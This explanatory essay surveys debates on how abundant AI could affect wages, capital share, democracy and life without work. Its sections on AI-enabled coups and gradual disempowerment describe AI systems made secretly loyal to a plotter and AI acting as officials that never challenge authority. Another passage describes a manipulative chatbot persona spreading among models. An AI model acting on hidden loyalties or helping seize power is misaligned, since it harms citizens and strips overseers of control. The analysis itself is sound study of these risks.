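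Both bottlenecks seem real today. But the first lasts only until robots become cheap, and robots that build robots would hasten that. Verification is already partly automatic in mathematics, where computers check proofs. The need for human verification may last longer where the law requires a person to take the blame.

### When wages fall

Restrepo's argument for a floor under total wages assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. But workers in a zone without AI would also need land and energy, and they would have to bid against the AI economy for both.

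*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) gives the formula Y = A F(K, L + M), where Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital, L is human labor, and M is machines that do the same work as people. Suppose capital receives 40 percent of income and labor 60 percent, whatever their quantities, and machines arrive that can do nine times as much work as the entire human workforce. Output roughly quadruples, but wages fall by 60 percent because ten times as much labor, human and machine, now shares the same buildings and equipment.

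If investors then increase buildings and equipment tenfold, wages recover completely. But if K is land, nobody can do that, and wages stay down unless technology becomes about two and a half times as productive. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if it didn't, the total of wages and land rents would still rise, though this would help a farmer who owns the farm much more than a tenant.

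Scarce computing power protects wages, at least in Restrepo's model, because each hour of human work then saves the employer valuable computing power.

A wage can also be positive and still too low to live on. If data centers could outbid families for electricity, or solar farms could outbid farmers for land, a family's wage would have to cover higher prices for power or food.

### Would the capital share reach 100 percent?

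In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise the capital share but argues that the share need not approach 100 percent. He describes three possibilities: the capital share stays at its historical 30 to 40 percent, climbs to perhaps 50 to 70 percent and stops, or approaches 100 percent. He objects that Trammell and Patel skip the second possibility.

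His main argument is that people save only if they expect a return, which he puts at 3 to 5 percent a year, and that investments must also cover depreciation. Fast progress raises depreciation because last year's chips become obsolete. With depreciation of 30 percent and a required return of 3 percent, an investment has to produce 33 percent a year. For the capital share to reach 100 percent, every additional machine would have to produce at least that much forever.

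The return investors require can greatly affect labor's share of income, as the worked example shows. When *t* is 0.5, an extra unit of capital at first yields 40 percent a year, and the yield falls toward 16 percent as capital accumulates. If investors require 33 percent, they stop when the capital stock has only doubled, and workers keep just over half of all income. If they require only 10 percent, they never stop, and the labor share falls toward zero. The yields depend on the example's arbitrary units, but the required return still determines which outcome occurs.

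It is less clear whether the hurdle is too high. A robot factory that could build a copy of itself in a year would yield around 100 percent a year. Obsolescence also differs from wear, because a chip that loses value when a better one appears can still do as much work as before, and the same money now buys more computing power. Investors need compensation for the fall in price, as Albrecht says, but the economy's productive capacity can still grow.

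He also says that labor would become worthless if capital and labor were perfect substitutes. In the last row of the table, where they are perfect substitutes, the wage doesn't change. But in *You are not a horse*, Albrecht concedes the larger point that if AI were a perfect substitute, any cost advantage would lead employers to use only AI. He disputes that AI will ever be one.

His middle possibility may well describe the first decade or two better than either extreme, but it would still be a huge change. If the labor share fell from 60 to 30 percent, the economy would have to double in size just to keep workers' total income the same.

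### Would people still pay for people?

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the robots if every material desire is already met. But robots that can make things for everyone won't necessarily do so. Even very cheap goods cost something, and a person without wages, assets or government support can't pay. A small tax on a vast economy could solve this, but people would then depend on the tax.

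Thompson also points to farming, which employed about 81 percent of Americans in 1810 and about 1 percent two centuries later. Workers moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined, which is a good reason not to infer mass unemployment from a list of jobs that AI can do. But they moved to factories and offices because machines couldn't yet do the work there, whereas under full automation AI could do the new jobs too.

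His strongest argument is that "humans want humans". Some people will pay more for a painting or a podcast because a person made it, and no improvement in AI can change who made it. The economist Alex Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, has developed this idea more carefully. His *What will be scarce?* predicts that workers will move into a "relational sector", where human involvement is part of what customers are buying. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Imas gave the example of a doctor whose paperwork and diagnoses are automated, but whose patients will pay extra to hear the news from a person.

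In an experiment with real money, Imas and his coauthors asked people how much they would pay for an art print, telling some that a person had made it and others that AI had. People would pay much more for the human print when it was the only copy than when it was one of 500, but the number of copies made no difference to what they would pay for the AI print. Buyers seem to have been paying partly for a connection with the artist. This is mildly encouraging for ordinary workers, because one star can't have a personal connection with millions of customers. But an experiment with one art print is weak evidence of how much of their income people would spend this way.

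Trammell took this reply seriously enough to write a second essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He starts by showing that even a weak taste for human-made goods could keep the labor share high. Let a person's satisfaction be

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one. Keep L at 1, since the number of people doesn't grow. When K is also 1, about 9 percent of spending goes to human-made goods. When K is 5, the figure is 52 percent, and when K is 10, it is 99 percent. People have so many machine-made goods by then that another one is worth almost nothing to them, and they spend their money on concerts.

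Trammell nevertheless expects the labor share to fall toward zero, mainly because people wouldn't run out of other things to buy. In the interview he imagined a Mongolian of the distant past trying to predict how a rich, automated society would spend its money. The Mongolian might expect people to get their fill of horses, yogurt and yurts and spend the rest on singers. But people invented many more things to buy, and the share spent on singers stayed negligible. All US spending on arts, entertainment and recreation is only 1.1 percent of GDP.

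The money could also go to other things. Governments might spend without limit to have a stronger army than their rivals, and some people would pay almost anything for extra years of life. Time is also limited, so a person might decline even a free concert by a human performer because some machine-made entertainment would be far more engaging.

Imas cautions that economists have been poor forecasters of such things and lack the data to say how strong the preference for human work is. Looking at what the rich buy now may not help. In an exchange Imas published, Trammell compared this to studying the rich of medieval England to learn how an American with $40,000 spends money today.

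Thompson is probably right that some human work would survive, but we can't tell from the evidence how much people would spend on it. Customers would also need a source of income. If former accountants and drivers sold coffee and companionship to one another, they would still spend part of their income on things made by machines, and that money would go to the machines' owners. Unless they owned some of the machines themselves, they would need to sell to people who did.

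### Would property survive?

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows easily from their premises, but that the premises describe an absurd world. He points out that they assume people would still own the capital, and everyone would respect that ownership, even when AI systems did all the work and far outmatched their owners. If AI systems could own property, he expects they would end up with nearly all of it because they would be better investors. If they couldn't, he doubts the property system would remain workable.

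Thompson also doubts that today's property laws would last, but he thinks people's understanding of property would change a great deal if the world moved toward abundance. History supports the doubt more than either prediction. Revolutionary governments have seized estates and factories, and democracies have broken up large landholdings by law, sometimes helping the poor and sometimes not.

Mowshowitz's objection seriously challenges forecasts about who will own galaxies, which he mocks, but it does little to show that ordinary workers would keep their share. If property rights collapsed because AI systems or a small group took everything, most people would lose their savings as well as their wages. Growiec and colleagues make a similar point with their model, in which the income of a country's population is the same whether the gains go to foreigners or to AI systems that own themselves.

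He is also less troubled than Patel by inequality itself. He would be happy for other people to own galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth, did not age, and could enjoy his life in peace. But he notes that people without capital or useful labor would live on what amounts to charity, from either a government or private donors.

The objection is also weaker over a rapid transition than over centuries. Courts would probably keep enforcing today's property titles for the first decade or two, so a claims processor who lost her job would still owe rent to the landlord who owns her building.

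## The case that power would concentrate and democracy weaken

The claims processor who lost her job would still have a vote. She could use it to demand a share of what the machines produce. If enough people did the same, losing their wages might not hurt them much, but only as long as the government had to respond to voters.

Rulers have always needed large numbers of workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this need may have done more than elections to keep governments roughly in line with what people want. States built schools to get skilled workers and extended political rights to motivate their armies. Even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order. Abundant AI could take over all four roles.

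People who accept this premise disagree about what would follow. Governments might neglect their citizens, today's rich might become a permanent upper class, a small group might seize the state, or people might gradually lose their influence without anyone planning it. These outcomes could occur together, but each depends on a different assumption, so evidence against one does little to rule out the others.

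### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that states and companies that earn their money from AI will lose the incentive to invest in people. Suppose a government taxes output at 30 percent, and a year of school costs it $10,000 per pupil and adds $50,000 to what the pupil produces over a working life. The government gets $15,000 back in tax, so it has a financial reason to fund schools even if its rulers don't care about children. If AI does the work instead, schooling adds nothing to output, and the government gets none of its $10,000 back.

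The name comes from the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse government and poorer citizens than their wealth would suggest. But such countries vary a lot. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

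Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think autocrats share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine aren't reassured, because a ruler who funds hospitals out of fear can stop once the threat passes, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones might end that threat permanently.

Norway is the best counterexample. It gets about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil, and its people have benefited greatly. The national oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine attribute this to Norway already being a stable democracy with honest and competent officials when it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. That finding should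 encourage people in established democracies more than it seems to encourage Drago and Laine, who stress that few countries are as well run as Norway.

Researchers also dispute whether oil causes autocracy at all. Earlier studies had mostly compared oil states with other states. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make a country less democratic. Bad government may instead come first, and leave a country with little to sell except oil. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did start to hold back democracy around the end of the 1970s, after many governments had nationalized their oil industries and begun to keep the profits.

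If Andersen and Ross are right, the comparison with AI is weaker than it looks, because the profits from AI go mainly to private companies. A government funded mainly by taxes on those companies would depend less on its citizens but heavily on the companies, so it might have to please the companies instead.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country. Drago and Laine would take a much higher share, like that of oil in Norway or Saudi Arabia, as a sign that the curse is taking hold. But the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to Norway's share from oil, and almost three quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. The revenue mix alone is therefore not enough to distinguish the best case from one of the worst. Established democracies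 cutting schools and health care as wage tax revenue disappeared would be stronger evidence. If they kept spending anyway, the argument would look much weaker.

The argument is weakest on voting. Drago and Laine say the powerful care about ordinary people because they bring in money and can remove rulers through elections or revolt. Abundant AI would mean the powerful no longer need ordinary people for money, but it wouldn't by itself end elections. Pensioners mostly do no paid work and can't strike, yet rich democracies spend huge sums on them, in large part because they vote.

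But pensioners have allies among workers, including soldiers and tax officials, who expect to retire one day and would be furious if the government abandoned their parents. With abundant AI, almost everyone would be in the pensioners' position, and few people with economic leverage would be left to take their side. Pensioners are therefore good evidence that a group can keep its political power without working, but much weaker evidence that a whole population can.

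### A society in which nobody can rise

Laine had already published a related argument under the name L Rudolf L. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) starts from the observation that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace most human labor.) A rich investor who knows no mathematics can't easily tell a great mathematician from a mediocre one. Great mathematicians are also rare, and many care more about their subject than about a higher salary.

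AI would remove these obstacles. Once an AI system has been shown to do good research, anyone who can pay for the computers can run a thousand copies of it, whereas human researchers may turn down a job for more interesting work. A venture capital fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without having to find any founders. The rich could buy more with their money than ever, and a gifted person with no money would have nothing to offer them.

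L Rudolf L thinks this would make society static, because much social change comes from outsiders who rise through ability. He doubts that governments would correct the imbalance, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history which finds that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and hardly ever from deliberate political choice. His best case is something like a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives comfortably but people can't change their social position, and a family might owe its influence to an uncle who once worked at OpenAI.

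He makes a reasonable case that capital would matter more, but it is less clear that the same people would keep owning the capital that matters. Kulveit and colleagues mention England's landed aristocrats, who entered the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. If talent became plentiful, something else would become scarce, perhaps electricity or permission to build, and whoever controlled it might replace today's rich. The claims processor would lose leverage whether or not that happened, and she is unlikely to control the scarce resource.

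So far the AI industry has brought more upheaval than stability. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, compete with far older and richer companies. But their founders succeeded before AI could do a founder's job. L Rudolf L's view would gain support if new companies stopped displacing old ones and employers stopped paying a premium for star researchers, and would lose support if people who started with little kept reaching the top after AI could do most jobs.

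### Seizing a state with fewer accomplices

Both of these arguments could hold even if elections continued. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group might abolish elections or make them meaningless.

Would-be dictators have always needed other people's help. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who included the defense minister and the head of the KGB tried to take power. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If a plot needs 100 people, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing or talking, the chance that all of them go along is about 0.6 percent. If AI cuts the number of accomplices to ten, that chance rises to about 60 percent. Real conspirators influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative, but a plot is much easier to carry out when it needs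 fewer people.

Davidson and his coauthors describe three ways that AI could replace the human accomplices needed to seize power. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey the leader personally. Someone could secretly make AI systems loyal to themselves before a government adopts them. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to outmaneuver everyone else.

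All of this assumes that a state would give AI control over much of its force and administration without first making sure that no single person could misuse it. Military competition might make governments that careless, but today's leaders would have strong reasons to be careful, since they would be among the victims.

The AI systems might also refuse, because developers could train them to reject illegal orders, as soldiers are supposed to do. This could work better than it does with people, because copies of a model tend to behave alike. If one copy wouldn't fire on a crowd, a million copies probably wouldn't either. But if someone trained the refusal away, no minority would be left to refuse. Illegal orders are also hard to define when a president and a supreme court both claim to have the law on their side. And some governments won't want AI that can refuse them. Kulveit and colleagues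 think one attraction of AI officials is that they don't "challenge authority based on personal convictions".

Rival centers of power are probably a better safeguard. Courts, legislatures, competing AI companies and foreign governments would all have reasons to resist a coup, and they could use AI to detect one. They would need systems about as good as the plotters', so Davidson and his coauthors want several independent institutions to have access to the strongest models.

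It would be a bad sign if a government replaced much of its police or army with AI that answered to one office, or if auditors found a hidden loyalty in a widely used model. Laws requiring several independent officials to authorize such systems would be a good sign, especially if the systems also refused unlawful orders in tests.

### Lock-in

Most dictatorships in history have ended, usually because the ruler died, the army changed sides, the economy failed, mass protests broke out or a foreign power invaded. AI could weaken several of these causes at once. It could keep enforcing a founder's instructions after the founder's death, replace soldiers who might mutiny, and identify dissidents before they can organize. That could raise the chance of *lock-in*, in which a state of affairs, such as a regime or a distribution of wealth, becomes practically permanent.

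A regime can last a very long time without being invulnerable. If it has a 2 percent chance of falling each year, it will last 50 years on average, and its chance of surviving two centuries is less than 2 percent. If the annual chance of falling drops to 0.1 percent, the average rises to 1,000 years, and the chance of surviving two centuries rises to 82 percent.

To get the risk that low, a regime would have to eliminate nearly all the threats to it. Suppose five causes contribute equally to the original 2 percent. If AI eliminates four of them, 0.4 percent remains, and the regime has about a 45 percent chance of surviving two centuries. That is frightening, but far from permanent rule. A dictatorship with a strong foreign rival might therefore be much less secure than one that ruled the world.

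New technology has ended earlier concentrations of power. Drago and Laine retell an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper about competition between states. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot warriors could dominate the battlefield. Power spread out again when armies later adopted iron, which was plentiful enough to arm all their soldiers. To avoid the same fate as the chariot warriors, a regime would need to control the next important technology as well as the current one. A regime that owned the best AI might manage that for a long time if AI did most of the inventing.

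Some people fear concentrated power more than unemployment or even a severe depression, in large part because it could become locked in. An economy can recover from a bad decade, and a country that still has elections can change a bad policy.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could end up powerless even if nobody tried to seize power and every AI system did what its user asked. They examine the economy, culture and the state separately, then look at how the three affect one another.

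Companies replace workers, and later managers, with AI because it is cheaper and faster. Officials adopt AI because it drafts rules and processes cases faster than they can, and because they fear that rival countries will adopt it first. Politicians still make the final decisions, but they increasingly rely on AI for explanations of the law and advice on what to change. Elections continue, but votes have less and less influence on what the government does.

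The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas to each other, which could remove this limit. In early 2023, Microsoft's chatbot became famous for a moody, sometimes manipulative persona called Sydney. People wrote about Sydney online, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and even models from other companies now adopt the persona with little prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it shows how a pattern nobody designed can spread among AI systems.

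Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't rely on a healthy government to correct a bad economy, or a healthy culture to correct a bad government, because influence between them can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to sway both lawmakers and public attitudes. Repairs can also backfire. If wages disappear and the government sends everyone a monthly payment, the payment solves the immediate problem, but citizens then depend on the government for money while it no longer depends on their taxes.

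They distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people live well but have little control, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they lose even basic security and freedom. They compare the relative kind to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways thriving but who have little influence over the states they live in. Further argument is needed to show that relative disempowerment would lead to the absolute kind, because people with little influence may still get a pleasant life from institutions that have no reason to take it away.

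The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In them, people slide toward catastrophe without organizing, striking or voting for anyone who promises to stop it. He borrows a historian's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. The lack of resistance seems to be the most serious gap in the scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues do allow for resistance, but they expect that it would usually mean giving up some of AI's benefits, and that countries that did so would fall behind those that didn't. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially comforting either, since he thinks merely expecting very advanced AI could cause major social conflict.

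AI might make resistance easier, but it wouldn't give people anything to withhold if the government ignored them. The claims processor's assistant could read a 900-page budget bill overnight, find the clause that cuts her payment, and help her contact the 40,000 other people it affects. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully. Such tools would overcome ignorance and poor organization, which are real obstacles today, but the government could use its own AI to anticipate a protest.

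Competition between states and companies would help prevent a coup, but it speeds up this kind of drift. A single authority strong enough to stop the competition would be an obvious target for a coup. It is therefore hard to reduce one danger without making the other worse.

To detect the drift, Kulveit and colleagues would track AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how complicated laws become. But measures of activity can mislead. Anthropic said its AI, Claude, was writing over 90 percent of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), but we can't tell from that figure who decided what to build. It would help to know how often people overrule AI systems, and whether anything changes when they do. The strongest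 evidence against gradual disempowerment would be a government withdrawing a profitable AI system because voters objected, and not bringing it back under another name.

### The dispute of November 2026

Some people in the AI industry expect to hand over control to AI and think it might be for the best. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He urged his audience to reject it in the lecture on which he based that essay. He said that people in the industry agree "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

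The November 25 Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions who said that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, where it seems wrong to insist on a human driver once AI makes fewer fatal mistakes than people do. Mills quoted Amodei's February remark that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over", along with his statement that people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions.

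Rival executives publicly opposed a handover to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", and accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" while they built much the same products. Axios stood by its report, and Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei about the slogans.

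Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks one can reasonably infer Amodei's support for a handover from his essays and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He also cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published *Handing over humanity* (2026), so her figure is closer to an impression than a survey. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, criticizes the whole industry more harshly. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI.

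Amodei's main defense was that Mills had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The difference is real, and most people who would ride in a driverless taxi don't want AI to govern them. But governing consists largely of tasks. Suppose an official has to approve 400 AI-prepared benefit decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each. She can stop any decision and is legally responsible for all of them, but working out whether the AI had treated a family fairly would take far longer than that.

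## Whether people would live well without being needed for work

Suppose the politics turns out well, so that the claims processor and her husband get a generous payment that nobody can take away, and the government still answers to voters. The payment would replace their wages, but their jobs also filled the day, gave them a place in society and made them feel useful. People disagree about whether the couple could find those things elsewhere.

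### Keynes and the problem of leisure

During the Great Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that within a hundred years living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high, and the struggle to make a living would be more or less over. He thought this could be very good for people, but he also wrote of it with dread, because they would have to drop, within a few decades, habits bred into them over countless generations.

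Keynes drew his evidence from people who already had leisure. He wrote that many wives of well-off men in England and America no longer had to cook or clean, couldn't find anything more amusing to do, and had nervous breakdowns. He saw the rich as trying out the life of leisure before everyone else, and thought most of those without duties or ties had failed at it. He expected other people to do better with practice. In the meantime, he thought a fifteen-hour working week would satisfy most people's need to work.

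These were one man's impressions of his own social world. Most professions were also closed to the women he described, so their lack of choice may have hurt them more than having no chores.

Output per person in Britain and the United States has grown by an amount within the range Keynes forecast, yet full-time employees still work well over 30 hours a week. Keynes himself had suggested that, although some needs have a limit, the desire to be ahead of other people may not, which could explain the long hours. He imagined people choosing to work less as they got richer, but they mostly chose the extra income, so the long hours don't show that he was wrong about leisure. Abundant AI could take away the choice between working less and earning more.

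### When even hobbies have no practical point

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved" world, in which technology has solved every practical problem, and distinguishes two levels of human redundancy.

At the shallow level, machines do all the paid work, but people still have practical reasons for much of what they do at home. The father cooks because the family has to eat, runs to stay fit, and helps his daughter with fractions so that she'll understand them.

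At the deep level, those reasons disappear too. A machine cooks better than he does, a drug keeps him just as fit, and the AI tutor explains fractions more clearly and never gets tired. He can still do all three, but none requires his effort. Bostrom applies this argument to shopping, learning and much of parenting.

Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now, have richer experiences, for instance of beauty or understanding, and pursue activities for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do. Dropping the ball into the hole by hand or having a machine do it would be easier, but golfers aim to do it within the rules of the game. Some other purposes would survive because they depend on who does the thing. For example, if a grandmother wants her grandson to visit, a robot can't go in his place.

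Artificial purposes work for some people. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, and millions of people still play. But most of them also have jobs or families that need them, so the popularity of chess doesn't show that someone could live well with only artificial purposes.

Purposes that depend on particular people seem more likely to last, although they can conflict with those people's interests. If a father insists on teaching his daughter fractions himself, she may learn less than she would from an AI. To justify this, he would have to believe that his company is worth more to her than the better explanation. That will often be true, since few children care how well a parent reads a bedtime story, but it gets harder to believe as the gap between his teaching and the AI's widens.

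### The case for welcoming the end of work

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that people should be glad to see jobs go, as long as they get an income some other way. He thinks work is bad for most people, including many who say they like it. Employers control much of their employees' waking lives, secure jobs give way to short contracts, and work spreads into evenings and weekends. A single worker or company can do little about this, because competitors who don't make the same changes gain an advantage.

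Someone could accept all of these complaints and still want better jobs rather than an end to work. Shorter hours and stronger labor laws have already fixed some of the worst features of work without automation. Danaher's argument is therefore most persuasive for jobs that nobody has managed to improve.

Danaher is less optimistic about automation outside the workplace. If AI also makes the scientific discoveries and solves the social problems, people lose many of their chances to achieve something important. One response would be to merge with machines to keep up. Danaher prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people devote themselves to games, crafts and other projects with little at stake in the wider world. These don't have to involve virtual reality, and an amateur football league would qualify. He argues that the skill and the friendships would still be real.

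Many people see this as failure. In "Economic Possibilities for Artificial Intelligence", an essay in the second volume of *The Digitalist Papers*, the Stanford postdoctoral fellow Gabriel Unger complains that technologists don't realize "their utopia is other people's dystopia". The technology writer Wladawsky-Berger quotes the essay at length. Unger imagines how an unsympathetic critic would describe Silicon Valley's plans. You stay at home on a basic income, with AI companions and endless AI-made entertainment. Your children get AI to write their book reports, and the teacher's AI grades them. Unger argues that many enthusiasts are promoting nearly the same future in more flattering words.

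He hopes ordinary people will have exciting jobs and real relationships. Jobs are no answer if AI can do all of them better and more cheaply, but relationships might be, because losing a job doesn't force people to live alone with a screen.

Pathless Path's *People Love Work* (2026) argues that a stigma around admitting how central work is to people's lives makes it hard for ordinary people to object when leaders get excited about a world without it. People seem more willing to admit this in polls. In a US survey from December 2025, 67 percent said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

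### What happens to people who lose their jobs

Many people already live without paid work, and researchers have followed them for decades. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) review much of this research. They work at Google DeepMind, and they chose the studies by judgment rather than by a fixed protocol. They think income payments alone would fall well short of what people need, which isn't an especially convenient conclusion for an AI company.

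Unemployment is bad for people, and not only because they have less money. The best evidence comes from factory closures, in which everyone loses their job whatever their health or ability. One study in Denmark found that the death rate among displaced workers was 79 percent higher in the year of the closure and still 11 percent higher 20 years later. If two in a thousand would normally have died in a year, a 79 percent increase would raise that to between three and four. Denmark has a strong welfare state, so the figures could be worse elsewhere.

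The effect of unemployment on happiness depends on what researchers ask. According to some research, unemployed people feel about as good as employed people over the course of a day, because they spend more of it on leisure and many people dislike working. But they are much less satisfied with their lives as a whole.

In the early 1980s, the psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that unemployment harms people because they lose more than income. A job also provides five things that are not why people take it: a structure to the day, social contact, status, regular activity and a purpose shared with others. David Fryer replied that the real problem was poverty, which stops people from planning their lives. A later study of unemployed Australians suggested that both were partly right. Financial strain best predicted how people were doing, but status, structure and shared purpose also mattered, while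 social contact and regular activity did not.

That is moderately good news for the claims processor, since a generous payment would remove the largest problem. Surveys across Europe also count against Unger's picture of solitary lives, because they show that unemployed people don't necessarily see less of their friends and family. They do give up clubs and expensive outings, largely because they can't afford them. However, none of those people had an AI companion that would talk with them at any time and for as long as they liked.

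### How much of the harm is stigma

Unemployment is a poor guide to a world without jobs because unemployed people live among people who work. They may feel ashamed, and their neighbors may think they aren't trying.

Researchers can partly separate the shame of unemployment from its other effects by studying unemployed people who reach retirement age. A German study found that they became significantly more satisfied with their lives when they went from being unemployed to being retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 percent when people passed the early retirement age. These results are hard to explain unless a substantial part of the harm of unemployment comes from breaking the social rule that people of working age should work.

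If so, the harm might shrink once nobody is expected to work. A British study supports this, finding that unemployment hurts people less when their partner or many others in their region are also out of work. But the Danish study found that job loss raised the death rate more where local unemployment was high. People in those places may feel less ashamed but still be in greater danger, perhaps because they take longer to find another job.

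The rule would also take time to disappear. Even a rapid transition would probably not end all jobs at once, so the claims processor could spend years at home while the electrician next door still went to work. Chan and colleagues expect such uneven job losses to preserve the old norms.

### The evidence from retirement

The evidence from retired people is much more encouraging. In several large US surveys, more than 90 percent of them said they were satisfied with their lives. When one researcher followed people into retirement, about 70 percent stayed roughly as happy as before, 25 percent became less happy and then recovered, and 5 percent became happier. No group suffered a lasting decline. But the sample included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring, and they were probably healthier than average.

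Retirement also has drawbacks. Economists who compared countries with different retirement rules found that people who stop work early lose more of their memory and other mental abilities. On average, retired people report slightly less purpose in life. But people who leave physically hard jobs, or jobs in which they had little say, often report more purpose, as Danaher would expect.

Volunteering seems to protect people against some of these losses, and the benefits show up at just one hour a week. Healthy, sociable people are more likely to volunteer, so volunteering may cause only part of the apparent benefit. If even half of that benefit is real, people need far less structured activity than a full-time job provides.

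This evidence is hard to apply to abundant AI, mainly because most retired people chose to stop working. Between 20 and 30 percent feel they were forced out, for example by an employer or bad health, and they do noticeably worse even after researchers adjust for health and income. A study of mothers found much the same. Whether their situation matched what they wanted mattered most, and those who stayed at home but wished they had a job fared worst. A rapid transition would look more like forced retirement, at least for people who liked their work.

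Retired people have also spent decades working and tend to feel they have earned their rest. Nobody knows whether a 20-year-old who had never had a job, and never would, could feel the same way.

### Money without the obligation to work

Lottery winners come closer to a free choice about whether to work. In studies from Sweden and the United States, between 85 and 89 percent kept working. The average Swedish prize was just under $400,000, which would yield only about $16,000 a year at 4 percent interest, so it isn't surprising that most of those winners kept their jobs. But in one American study the average prize was $7.2 million, and the winners who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million.

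Most people who could afford to quit their jobs didn't, but this may be weaker evidence against Danaher than it looks. Many of the Swedish winners cut their hours or took several weeks of unpaid leave. Someone with $5 million in the bank can also quit whenever the boss becomes unbearable, which removes much of what Danaher objects to. The winners may not have liked work much until they were free to leave it. Either way, they kept jobs that somebody needed them to do, and abundant AI might not leave them that option.

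The largest US trial of unconditional cash tested a smaller change. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. A lottery decided who got the larger sum, so differences between the groups should reflect the money. In the first results, published in 2024, the $1,000 group worked a little over an hour less per week than the comparison group and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but this faded by the second.

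The trial gives some reason to doubt that people would stop working as soon as they got a payment. It is much weaker evidence about life without work, because recipients couldn't safely live on $12,000 a year, they knew when the money would end, and everyone around them still had to earn a living. The benefits may have faded because people got used to the extra money, or because they were already worrying about the end of the payments. A permanent income for a whole country could have quite different effects.

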